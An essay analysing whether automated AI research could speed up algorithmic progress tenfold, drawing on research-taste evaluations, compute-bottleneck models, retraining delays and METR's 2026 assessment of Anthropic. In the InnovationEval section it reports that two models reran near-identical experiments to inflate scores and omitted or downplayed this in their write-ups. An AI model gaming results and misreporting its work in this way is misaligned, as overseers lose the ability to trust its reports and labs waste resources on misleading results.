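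Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new methods among 540 of the models' final submissions. The most original submissions adapted a published technique, and most combined or tuned existing methods. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because none of the human experts invented a new method either. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little to invent one, or the tasks don't require it.

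As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model. The share of simulations in which improvements in taste are enough to keep speeding up AI research rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that taste improves as fast in a frontier lab as on their small tasks, and that the ability to choose problems improves just as quickly.

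### Tests of open-ended research

Models have done much worse when they had to come up with a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can match a recent human discovery it has never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of chip time, and told them to invent something better without internet access.

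On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than found a new one. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

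So thousands of hours of computation produced very little, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner expects from automated researchers. The write-ups were also misleading, so people had to check everything before they could trust it. A lab that built on such results would waste further experiments.

Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper but still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results, where an experienced researcher might have persisted. The model needed both the right idea and the judgement to recognise that the early failures came from its own implementation or settings.

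InnovationEval has used only one discovery so far, SDPO, which sets a high standard. SDPO was published because it worked, and many other human projects with similar budgets presumably produced nothing worth publishing. Unless people attempt the same task, we can't tell whether achieving 15% of a successful paper's improvement is close to what a typical human team would manage or far below it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Instead of using fixed scores, they had the papers' human authors grade the agents' work. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question, but they are also the people best placed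 to spot a mistake that looks plausible.

Anthropic's reports on its own models also describe weaknesses in research judgement. In an informal survey of 18 Anthropic employees for Claude Mythos Preview's April 2026 system card, the model's main reported weaknesses included taste, checking its own work and managing vague, week-long tasks. Some of its apparent discoveries turned out to be "reliable execution of a human-specified approach". In an outside test, it rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, twice as many as the previous model. It missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. In a later assessment covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic still rated its model "well below" its human engineers at AI research and development.

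These failures are evidence about when AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job, but Aschenbrenner's forecast of a tenfold speed-up begins only after that. By his definition, a system that abandons good ideas and relies on lucky measurements isn't yet an automated researcher. The failures do suggest that AI's coding ability can be far ahead of its judgement. A lab could then have an enormous amount of cheap engineering while a few people still chose the experiments, and most of the compute savings from better judgement would come only once AI's judgement improved.

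Full automation wouldn't guarantee the tenfold gain either, because a system could do the whole job and still have no better research taste than a good human researcher. The lab would save the compute its staff now waste on mistakes, and it could apply its best judgement to every project. To gain more than that, it would need researchers that predict and choose experiments better than any person. TasteVal is the best evidence so far that this is possible, and the advantage it measured was about a factor of two, on small problems that someone else had chosen.

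## Efficiency gains on the same chips

Another of Aschenbrenner's replies to the objection about experiment compute is that more efficient training frees up compute for more experiments, which help researchers find further efficiency gains. If automated researchers halve the computation that training takes, the lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The lab can keep finding such savings, whereas it can cut out wasted runs only once. Situational Awareness assumes that every order of magnitude (OOM) of training efficiency gives the lab an OOM more effective compute for its experiments.

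### How the loop raises the ceiling

In a CES function with a negative ρ, a fixed K puts a ceiling on the pace of progress, however many researchers the lab adds. In his Forethought article on compute bottlenecks, Davidson objects to holding K fixed at the number of chips. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so the scarce input is the number of experiments, which rises as algorithms become more efficient. If K counts experiments, doubling training efficiency raises K from 1 to 2 and doubles the ceiling, from 2 to 4 with equal weights and a ρ of −1.

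A lab with enough research labour to always work at this ceiling would start at twice Aschenbrenner's trend of 0.5 OOMs a year, so it would need 3.6 months to double the efficiency of training. It could then run twice as many experiments, and the next doubling would take 1.8 months. The third would take less than a month, after which the pace would be 16 times Aschenbrenner's trend. If this continued, the lab would complete infinitely many doublings in 7.2 months, which is absurd. The example leaves out that ideas get harder to find, which would slow the loop and might stop it. Still, it shows that a low ceiling at the start doesn't determine how fast progress could be later in the year.

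The weakness of this argument is that the lab can run twice as many experiments only if the models in them stay at the old level of capability. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine algorithms so efficient that any researcher with a laptop could run experiments that train a model of GPT-3's size. But they concede that if the best models were the size of a "GPT-12", researchers might learn little from a GPT-3 and have to train something like a GPT-10 instead.

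Experiments may have to grow as models improve, but not as fast as the models do. Suppose larger experiments absorb a fixed share of every efficiency gain, measured in OOMs. The table shows how many more experiments the same chips could run once training became 100,000 times as efficient.

| Share of each gain absorbed by larger experiments | Number of experiments after 5 OOMs of efficiency |
|---|---|
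| None | 100,000 times as many |
| Half | about 320 times as many |
| 80% | 10 times as many |
| All | no more than before |

Davidson's reply works well if the share is half or less. At 80%, the loop still yields ten times as many experiments by the end but helps the lab little in the early months. The last row represents the view that only near-frontier experiments count, which the available data neither confirm nor rule out.

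The one-to-one exchange also holds only if a new method saves as much compute in small experiments as in large training runs. The Transformer probably didn't, because its advantage over LSTMs seems to grow with scale, as the online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also stresses. By the estimates for 2017, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would have cut the compute needed for a lab's large training runs by a factor of about 77, but for its smallest experiments by a factor of only eight. The lab could therefore have run far fewer extra experiments than the savings in its large runs suggested.

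### Which savings pay for experiments

Aschenbrenner lists several kinds of saving together, and they differ in how much they help with experiments.

| Saving | What it does for AI researchers | What it does for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Allows better models, once the lab has trained them | Allows more experiments of every kind that involves training |
| Cheaper inference | Lets more of them run, or run faster | Helps only where models generate a lot of text |
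| Smaller models of equal ability | Lets more of them run | Allows more experiments on those models |
| Training on inference chips | Takes chips away from them | Adds chips once, with no gain in efficiency |

Some techniques make inference (running a finished model) more efficient without making training more efficient. Quantization, for example, stores a finished model's numbers less precisely, so each calculation takes less memory and time. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that efficiency gains in training often, but not always, carry over to inference, and that many gains in inference don't come from training.

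Situational Awareness still expects more efficient inference to help with experiments, noting that the cost of reaching a given score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, fell nearly a thousandfold in two years. It argues that automated researchers would quickly find similar gains and could then run 100 times as many experiments on new approaches to reinforcement learning. This is more plausible for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because in reinforcement learning the model learns by answering a very large number of practice questions, and producing the answers is inference. But the lab also has to adjust the model's parameters after each batch of answers, which is training. If answering takes 80% of the computation and becomes 100 times more efficient, the whole experiment still needs about a fifth of the original computation, so the lab could run only about five times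 as many experiments.

Smaller models of equal ability are more valuable. Eth and Davidson use the Chinchilla scaling laws to calculate the savings. A design that needs only a tenth of the parameters takes a tenth of the computation to run. Under those laws it also needs only a tenth of the text, so training it takes a hundredth of the computation. Aschenbrenner's example is Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which he describes as nearly 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 for similar performance in some areas. He suggests researchers could test new kinds of reinforcement learning on such models.

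Some small models perform well because they learned from a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The lab has to train the larger model first, so distillation doesn't reduce the computation needed to reach a new level of ability. But researchers can use the small model to run experiments on reinforcement learning or tool use with less computation, provided that the results also hold for the larger one.

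Aschenbrenner's last suggestion is a way to train models across all the chips a company normally uses for inference, which he thinks would provide at least ten times more compute. Small experiments fit on a few chips, so they can already run on inference chips. A new method would matter for large experiments and final training runs, which need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. The tenfold figure also conflicts with his estimate of 100 million researchers, because they are supposed to run on the same inference chips. If a company had ten times as many inference chips as training chips and left half of the inference chips to the researchers, the other half would raise the compute for training sixfold, and the company could make this gain only once.

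Researchers could also get more out of each chip during training, but there is less room for this than the gains in inference might suggest. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about algorithmic progress, reports that the share of the chips' maximum speed achieved by large training runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Engineers kept improving the software, but clusters also grew, and larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips. A run that already achieves 40% of the maximum can become at most 2.5 times faster this way. Most of the five OOMs would therefore have to come from methods that need fewer calculations.

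### Dividing the chips between researchers and experiments

Automated researchers run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. A lab that replaces its human researchers with AI and buys no hardware therefore starts with less experiment compute than it had before.

The CES function gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Aschenbrenner's estimates imply that all of a lab's chips together could supply about two million times the research labour of its human staff. With equal weights and no chips taken from experiments, a ρ of about −0.29 yields his tenfold speed-up from a million times the labour. The table uses the same ρ but splits the chips between AI researchers and experiments. The baseline is a human staff that uses all of the chips for experiments. The comparison ignores the chips needed for customers and final training runs.

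| Share of chips running AI researchers | Speed of progress compared with human staff |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 7.9 |
| 5% | 9.0 |
| 1% | 8.8 |
| 0.1% | 7.5 |

Splitting the chips evenly between researchers and experiments would halve the speed-up. Aschenbrenner assumes an even split when he counts 100 million researchers, but he doesn't propose it as the best one. On these assumptions, the lab would do best to run its researchers on about 4% of the chips. It would then lose only about a tenth of the hoped-for speed-up, and it would have no use for most of the 100 million researchers.

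By the same formula, the gain in speed depends heavily on which computation is saved. In a lab that runs its researchers on 5% of its chips, making inference twice as efficient would double the number of researchers but raise the speed only from 9.0 to 9.2. Halving the computation needed for every experiment would instead raise the speed to 17.6.

Greenblatt's formula leads to a different answer because it has no ceiling and gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. Doubling the number of experiments would speed up progress by 37%. Doubling the efficiency of inference would speed it up by 46% if the lab could use the whole saving for faster thinking, or by 21% if the lab only added copies and their value grew with the square root of their number. Under this formula, a lab would want to use a large part of its chips to run AI researchers. The value of each saving therefore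 depends on the same unsettled elasticity as the speed-up itself.

Making a model think faster also takes more chips. Situational Awareness cites an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a lab can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. For k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast uses the chips of 125 ordinary copies, so the lab loses four fifths of their combined output. But under the square-root rule, 125 copies are only as useful as one copy working about 11 times as fast, so the lab still gains from the exchange.

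Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this division of chips to future research. In his model, compute means only the chips that run AI researchers, and efficiency gains have the same effect as adding more researchers. He says the model therefore can't show whether a shortage of experiment compute or training compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion. These efficiency gains increase the supply of labour, which the objection already assumes is plentiful.

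Companies have begun to face this choice. OpenAI's heaviest users of AI agents use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). At $2 an hour for an H100, that would rent almost 150 chips around the clock. The agents probably occupy fewer chips, because OpenAI's prices to customers cover more than the cost of computation. Measured at those prices, use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about once a month, as Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A year at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000. Unless inference became cheaper almost as fast, this growth would soon take a large share of the chips away from experiments.

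Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents is growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which raw calculating speed doesn't capture. This growth comes from new chips, so it wouldn't help a lab with a fixed stock. But it suggests that a lab that keeps buying hardware will be able to add AI researchers more easily than experiments.

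### Why a thirteenfold fall in price is not cheaper research

The price of AI is falling so fast that a lab might seem likely to escape its compute limit soon. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to get various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could correctly answer 75% of the questions on a test of doctoral-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a drop of more than 700-fold.

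A 13-fold fall is 1.1 OOMs a year, twice the pace of Aschenbrenner's trend in algorithmic efficiency. Roodman and Bye measured the price of getting answers from finished models. Testing a new pretraining design requires training a model, and the price of answers doesn't show how much that costs. If the compute needed per experiment did fall at the same rate, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could run 13 times as many experiments after a year.

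Prices can also fall without better algorithms, because chips improve and companies cut their profit margins when rivals catch up. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability. The early fall would then partly reflect the end of that premium, which doesn't reduce the computation the company needs.

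*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that the price of achieving a given score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. A threefold fall is close to 0.5 OOMs a year, the trend Aschenbrenner started from. The rates also vary greatly between tests. Earlier work it cites found that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

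Even a threefold gain may be too much to expect for a lab's own AI researchers. The price falls for abilities that models already have, but a lab will want its best model to do its research. Aschenbrenner assumes that the price per token of the best models stays roughly constant, because they grow about as fast as inference gets cheaper. In that case, a year of progress gives the lab better researchers at the same price, and it can have many more of them only if it uses models no better than last year's.

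### The months a new model takes to train

Automated researchers can use a more efficient training method in their next experiment, but they don't become smarter until the lab trains a new model with it. The final training run for a leading model takes about three months. Such runs account for only a small part of labs' spending on research and development compute, so their length may be a bigger obstacle than the chips they use.

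Aschenbrenner's nine-day training run would use one of the five OOMs for speed and leave four for ability. A lab that has made training ten times as efficient can run its cluster for 90 days to get a model with ten times the effective compute of the last one, or for nine days to get a model about as good as the last one. The shorter run would leave the cluster free for experiments during the other 81 days.

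Shortening a training run sacrifices less when progress is fast, because a long run misses the discoveries researchers make after it starts. Suppose training methods improve at a steady 5 OOMs a year. A nine-day run can start 81 days later than a 90-day run and finish on the same date. It loses 1 OOM by using a tenth of the computation but gains 1.1 OOMs from the extra 81 days of discoveries, so its model is slightly better. On these assumptions, the best length is about 32 days, which beats the 90-day run by about 0.35 OOMs. Eth and Davidson also argue, without the arithmetic, that labs would want shorter runs in an intelligence explosion because their models would go out of date so quickly.

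Some efficiency improvements shorten a training run more than others. Training proceeds in steps, and each step has to finish before the next can begin. A method that needs fewer steps shortens the run on the same chips. If a method instead reduces the computation in each step, the chips have less work to divide among them and spend a larger share of their time communicating, so a tenfold cut in compute may not make the run ten times shorter.

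If a lab instead saved up its discoveries for a few large runs, or even one or two, models would improve in abrupt jumps, which Aschenbrenner calls "kind of scary". If five OOMs were split evenly between two runs, each new model would be 2.5 OOMs ahead of the previous one, about half the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and the lab would have no experience with models in between. Until the first run finished, the researchers making the discoveries would also be no more capable than at the start, except for improvements that need no new pretraining.

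Davidson's central estimate in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is that, once AI does all of the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the lab must also halve the length of its training runs. That takes a sixth doubling, which shortens training without improving the models, so progress takes about 20% longer to accelerate. If one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two, so the proportional delay is largest in the most extreme scenarios.

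This calculation assumes that labs shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also built spreadsheet models of a more sudden change, in which AI takes over the research while training still takes months. In most versions, efficiency at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the present pace. Without retraining, improvements take effect at once and all the compute goes into research. With retraining, half the compute goes into research and half into training the next models. The table gives the time until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. In reality, efficiency would have run into some other limit by then.

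| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Initial run of 100 days | Initial run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

With 100-day training runs, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Part of the delay comes from splitting the chips, which leaves research with half the compute it has in the version without retraining. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless labs have already cut their training runs to a month or less, or can make large gains without retraining.

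These figures don't translate directly into Aschenbrenner's forecast, because five OOMs in a year is a nearer goal than the end of the explosion. But they suggest a slow start. In the version with 100-day runs, effective training compute grows only about threefold, or half an OOM, in the first 100 days, while a steady pace of five OOMs a year would give 1.4 OOMs in that time. The models also make the optimistic assumption that research requires only AI workers running on the lab's chips, with no separate need for experiment compute. Any delay from a shortage of experiments would therefore add to the delay from retraining.

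Retraining wouldn't necessarily impose a minimum delay on every new generation. Eth and Davidson point out that if each run is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, even an endless series of runs takes a finite time. The total is the length of the first run divided by 1 − k, where k is the ratio of each run's length to the previous one's. If a lab started with a 90-day run and made each one a quarter shorter, the entire series would take 360 days. Each shortening would lose about 0.12 OOMs of ability, which is small compared with the gain if the lab had found an OOM of efficiency since the previous run.

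Labs can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools, or adding software that lets it work on a problem in stages. Davidson leaves most of these gains out of his main estimates and thinks they could make the explosion much faster. They would matter most in the first few months, before the lab's first new model is ready.

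## What AI companies measured in 2026

Aschenbrenner had no internal measurements when he forecast a tenfold speed-up, and in 2024 there was little to measure, because AI did only a small part of the research. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at some leading labs, and companies and outside evaluators had begun to estimate how much this sped up the labs' work. No lab held its chips fixed over this period, so the estimates may mix the effect of AI on researchers with the effect of new hardware.

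### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited the evaluators while it was preparing to go public.

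METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be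 surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Recent internal models make that interpretation hard to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

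Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress had sped up 1.97 times. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

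METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration in AI progress, perhaps about 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The evaluators also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

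Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the material that METR saw but could not describe. Those two would be the most relevant to Aschenbrenner's forecast.

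METR saw no significant bottleneck from experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, likewise reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck of any kind that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind these conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The prediction concerns Anthropic, which buys enormous numbers of chips and may expect no shortage of experiment compute because it expects to keep buying them.

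### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If overall progress has doubled in speed, AI must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) works out the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed 0.5 OOMs a year before the acceleration, as in Aschenbrenner's trend, the total was 1 OOM a year. Doubling that to 2 OOMs without faster growth in training compute would require algorithms to contribute 1.5 OOMs, three times as much as before. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the original growth, as Greenblatt estimates, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the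 size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Labour has to increase by a larger factor than the pace of algorithmic progress, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so with compute fixed, the pace rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace would require researchers to work four times as fast, and tripling it would require them to work nine times as fast.

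Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI contributed much, growth in a lab's staff and chips roughly made up for this and kept progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. Suppose ideas normally become 50% harder to find each year. At twice the usual pace, they become 2.25 times as hard to find in a year, so by the end of the year the lab needs 1.5 times as much combined input as its usual growth provides, on top of the doubling it needed at the start. If labour alone must supply the extra input, the uplift must rise from four to nine over the year. Cotra's own best guess for the uplift Anthropic needs now, after several months of faster progress, is about ten.

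Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would be worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. Under the square-root rule for copies, Anthropic would have needed a hundred times its staff to match this, and she doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough.

The calculation also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, the same steps would imply an initial uplift of only 2.1 to 2.6, before ideas get any harder to find. If it were 3 times, they would imply 16 to 25. The result also depends on the production function. In a CES function with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, roughly the manufacturing figure, a 2.5-fold pace requires an uplift of about 11 and a threefold pace requires 22, even without the allowance for harder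 ideas. Cotra's figure of ten is therefore best read as several times, and possibly much more.

### What staff report and what their code suggests

Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their uplift from internal models at about 12, which Cotra finds encouraging. Her own figure comes from test scores and theirs from their experience of the work, so the two are at least independent.

But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Kwa cites a 2025 METR experiment in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were new to the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff. Answers also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In a later METR survey (2026), the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Some of the speedup comes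 from doing tasks that weren't worth doing before. If Anthropic's staff were estimating speed, 12 is probably too high for the uplift in research output.

Anthropic's code output can be used to estimate the uplift without relying on people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, whose conclusions some of his colleagues at METR dispute, estimates how much this increased research productivity. He assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the rest of their work. In a Cobb-Douglas function with coding and other work as the two inputs, eight times the code and the same amount of other work make researchers √8, or 2.83, times as productive.

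Kwa's estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, staying within 3% of 2.83 over a wide range of elasticities. If more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will move their time from coding to thinking. For them to produce eight times the code in less time, AI must have sped up coding far more than eightfold, and the time this saves makes up for the low value of the extra code. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time on it, so AI needn't have sped it up as much.

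The same data show that coding can partly substitute for researchers' other work. If extra code were useless without extra thinking, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their output of both, so they would never have produced eight times the code. But this elasticity describes tasks within a researcher's job and can't be applied to labour and chips, because a researcher with abundant code may need less planning but still has to wait for a training run.

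A line of code in 2026 may also be worth less than one in 2024. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which is Kwa's middle guess, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. Researchers may also write code of little value because coding has become easy. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggests that wordiness and nearly worthless code together could reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.5-fold, which would give an uplift of 1.6 by the same formula. After allowing for these problems, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Any help that AI gives with choosing experiments or interpreting results would add to that figure.

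Estimates of the uplift also rose during the year. In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought that figure very unlikely if it meant a fourfold labour uplift, and his own guess was about 1.55. The table applies his formula to each estimate. It assumes that chips grow at their usual rate and that training compute supplies a third of AI progress, and it makes no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

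| Estimate (2026) | Labour uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, April | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, July, coding agents only | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, April | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic staff, November | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

METR's 1.9 lies between the last two rows. If METR is right, Greenblatt was too cautious in April or the models improved very quickly afterwards. Mowshowitz notes that he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Contributors' code output rose from 2.5 times the old level to eight times in the two quarters before July, so an estimate from the spring could have been right at the time and out of date by October.

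### The extra chips behind the acceleration

Cotra assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli thinks a sensible lab would have bought compute faster as its researchers became more productive.

His argument uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, one more chip adds 3.5 times as much progress as before. If the price of compute stays the same, the lab should keep adding chips until one more adds only as much progress as it did at the start, which happens when the lab has ten times as many chips. Algorithmic progress would then be ten times as fast, compared with 3.5 times as fast if the lab had added no chips.

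Labour contributes 0.55 orders of magnitude of that tenfold gain and compute contributes 0.45, and the split is the same for an uplift of any size. Applying this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI reduces AI's share to 44% and gives compute 36%. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

METR's finding about training compute does not contradict this, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Barlark's summary also includes remarks by Anthropic staff that fit Tadepalli's account. One researcher describes being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", and another says people can try ten ideas at once and see which succeed. A lab that works this way needs many more chips than one that tests ideas one at a time.

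Tadepalli's correction would also remove much of the gap between Cotra and Kwa. If Anthropic's experiment compute rose in proportion to its labour uplift, an uplift of 2.5, which is Kwa's central estimate, would be enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for harder ideas. With no extra chips, Greenblatt's formula gives a required uplift of 5.3 for the same speedup.

The weakest part of the argument is that the 44% and 36% come from what a lab ought to do rather than from records of what Anthropic did. Tadepalli needs experiment compute to have grown faster than its earlier trend, and no public figure shows whether it did. Anthropic has published how it allocates its compute, but only for one point in time, which can't show a change in growth. The company could afford more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue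 growth at about tenfold a year, and You finds that its spending on compute has grown fourfold a year since 2023. But much of that growth came before October 2025 and was already part of the old pace of progress.

He also assumes that the price of compute stays the same however much the lab uses, and admits that this is probably false. Anthropic has to get extra chips from suppliers or take them from training and paying customers. With revenue growing tenfold a year, demand from those customers was growing too. If every doubling of experiment compute makes the next chip more expensive, the lab will stop buying sooner and more of the credit should go to labour. The table shows the split between labour and compute for several rates of price increase, using a tenfold uplift as the example.

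| Rise in the cost of another chip with each doubling of experiment compute | Extra experiment compute the lab would choose | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 44% | 36% |
| 15% | 5.4 times | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 57% | 23% |
| 100% | 2.3 times | 62% | 18% |
| 150% | 2.0 times | 64% | 16% |

Tadepalli points to the last row, which shows that even if costs rose 2.5-fold with every doubling, AI would receive only about four fifths of the credit it shares with compute. This is a fair defence of the claim that compute mattered, but not of his headline result that AI's share is below half, which a cost increase of just 15% per doubling would overturn. Such an increase seems quite likely for a company whose customers compete with its researchers for the same chips.

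If labour and compute are less substitutable than a Cobb-Douglas function assumes, a faster workforce achieves less through speed alone and depends more on the extra chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's part of the shared credit would then stay under 75% even if costs rose fourfold with each doubling.

A lab may also be slow to reallocate its chips. AI would receive four fifths of the shared credit at constant prices only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier labs did not think about their allocation of compute every month. They probably do, but companies order chips and build data centres well in advance, so managers can want more experiment compute long before they get it.

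Alternatively, labour might deserve more credit than Greenblatt gives it. A labour exponent of 0.9 would restore most of AI's share, but Tadepalli calls it implausible. AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, and if they spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. Salaries are a doubtful guide when AI does much of the work, but they don't support an exponent as high as 0.9.

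METR may have credited AI with everything that followed from it, including the additional chips. Tadepalli considers this the charitable reading, since those chips would have been much less useful without AI to keep them in use. This way of counting is harmless for predicting what Anthropic will do next year, because the company will probably keep buying chips as its researchers get faster. But it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the same researchers could do with a fixed experiment budget.

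Suppose algorithmic progress at Anthropic has become 2.5 times as fast. If the company added chips in proportion to its labour uplift, progress would have been only 1.7 times as fast without those extra chips. A fixed stock of chips would slow progress further. If experiment compute normally grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's total spending has, a lab that bought no chips for a year would end it with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had. By Greenblatt's formula, that cuts the pace almost in half. Even with researchers working 2.5 times as fast as before, the lab would then progress at 0.9 times its old pace. If the whole 2.5-fold gain in progress had come from labour, the figure would be 1.3.

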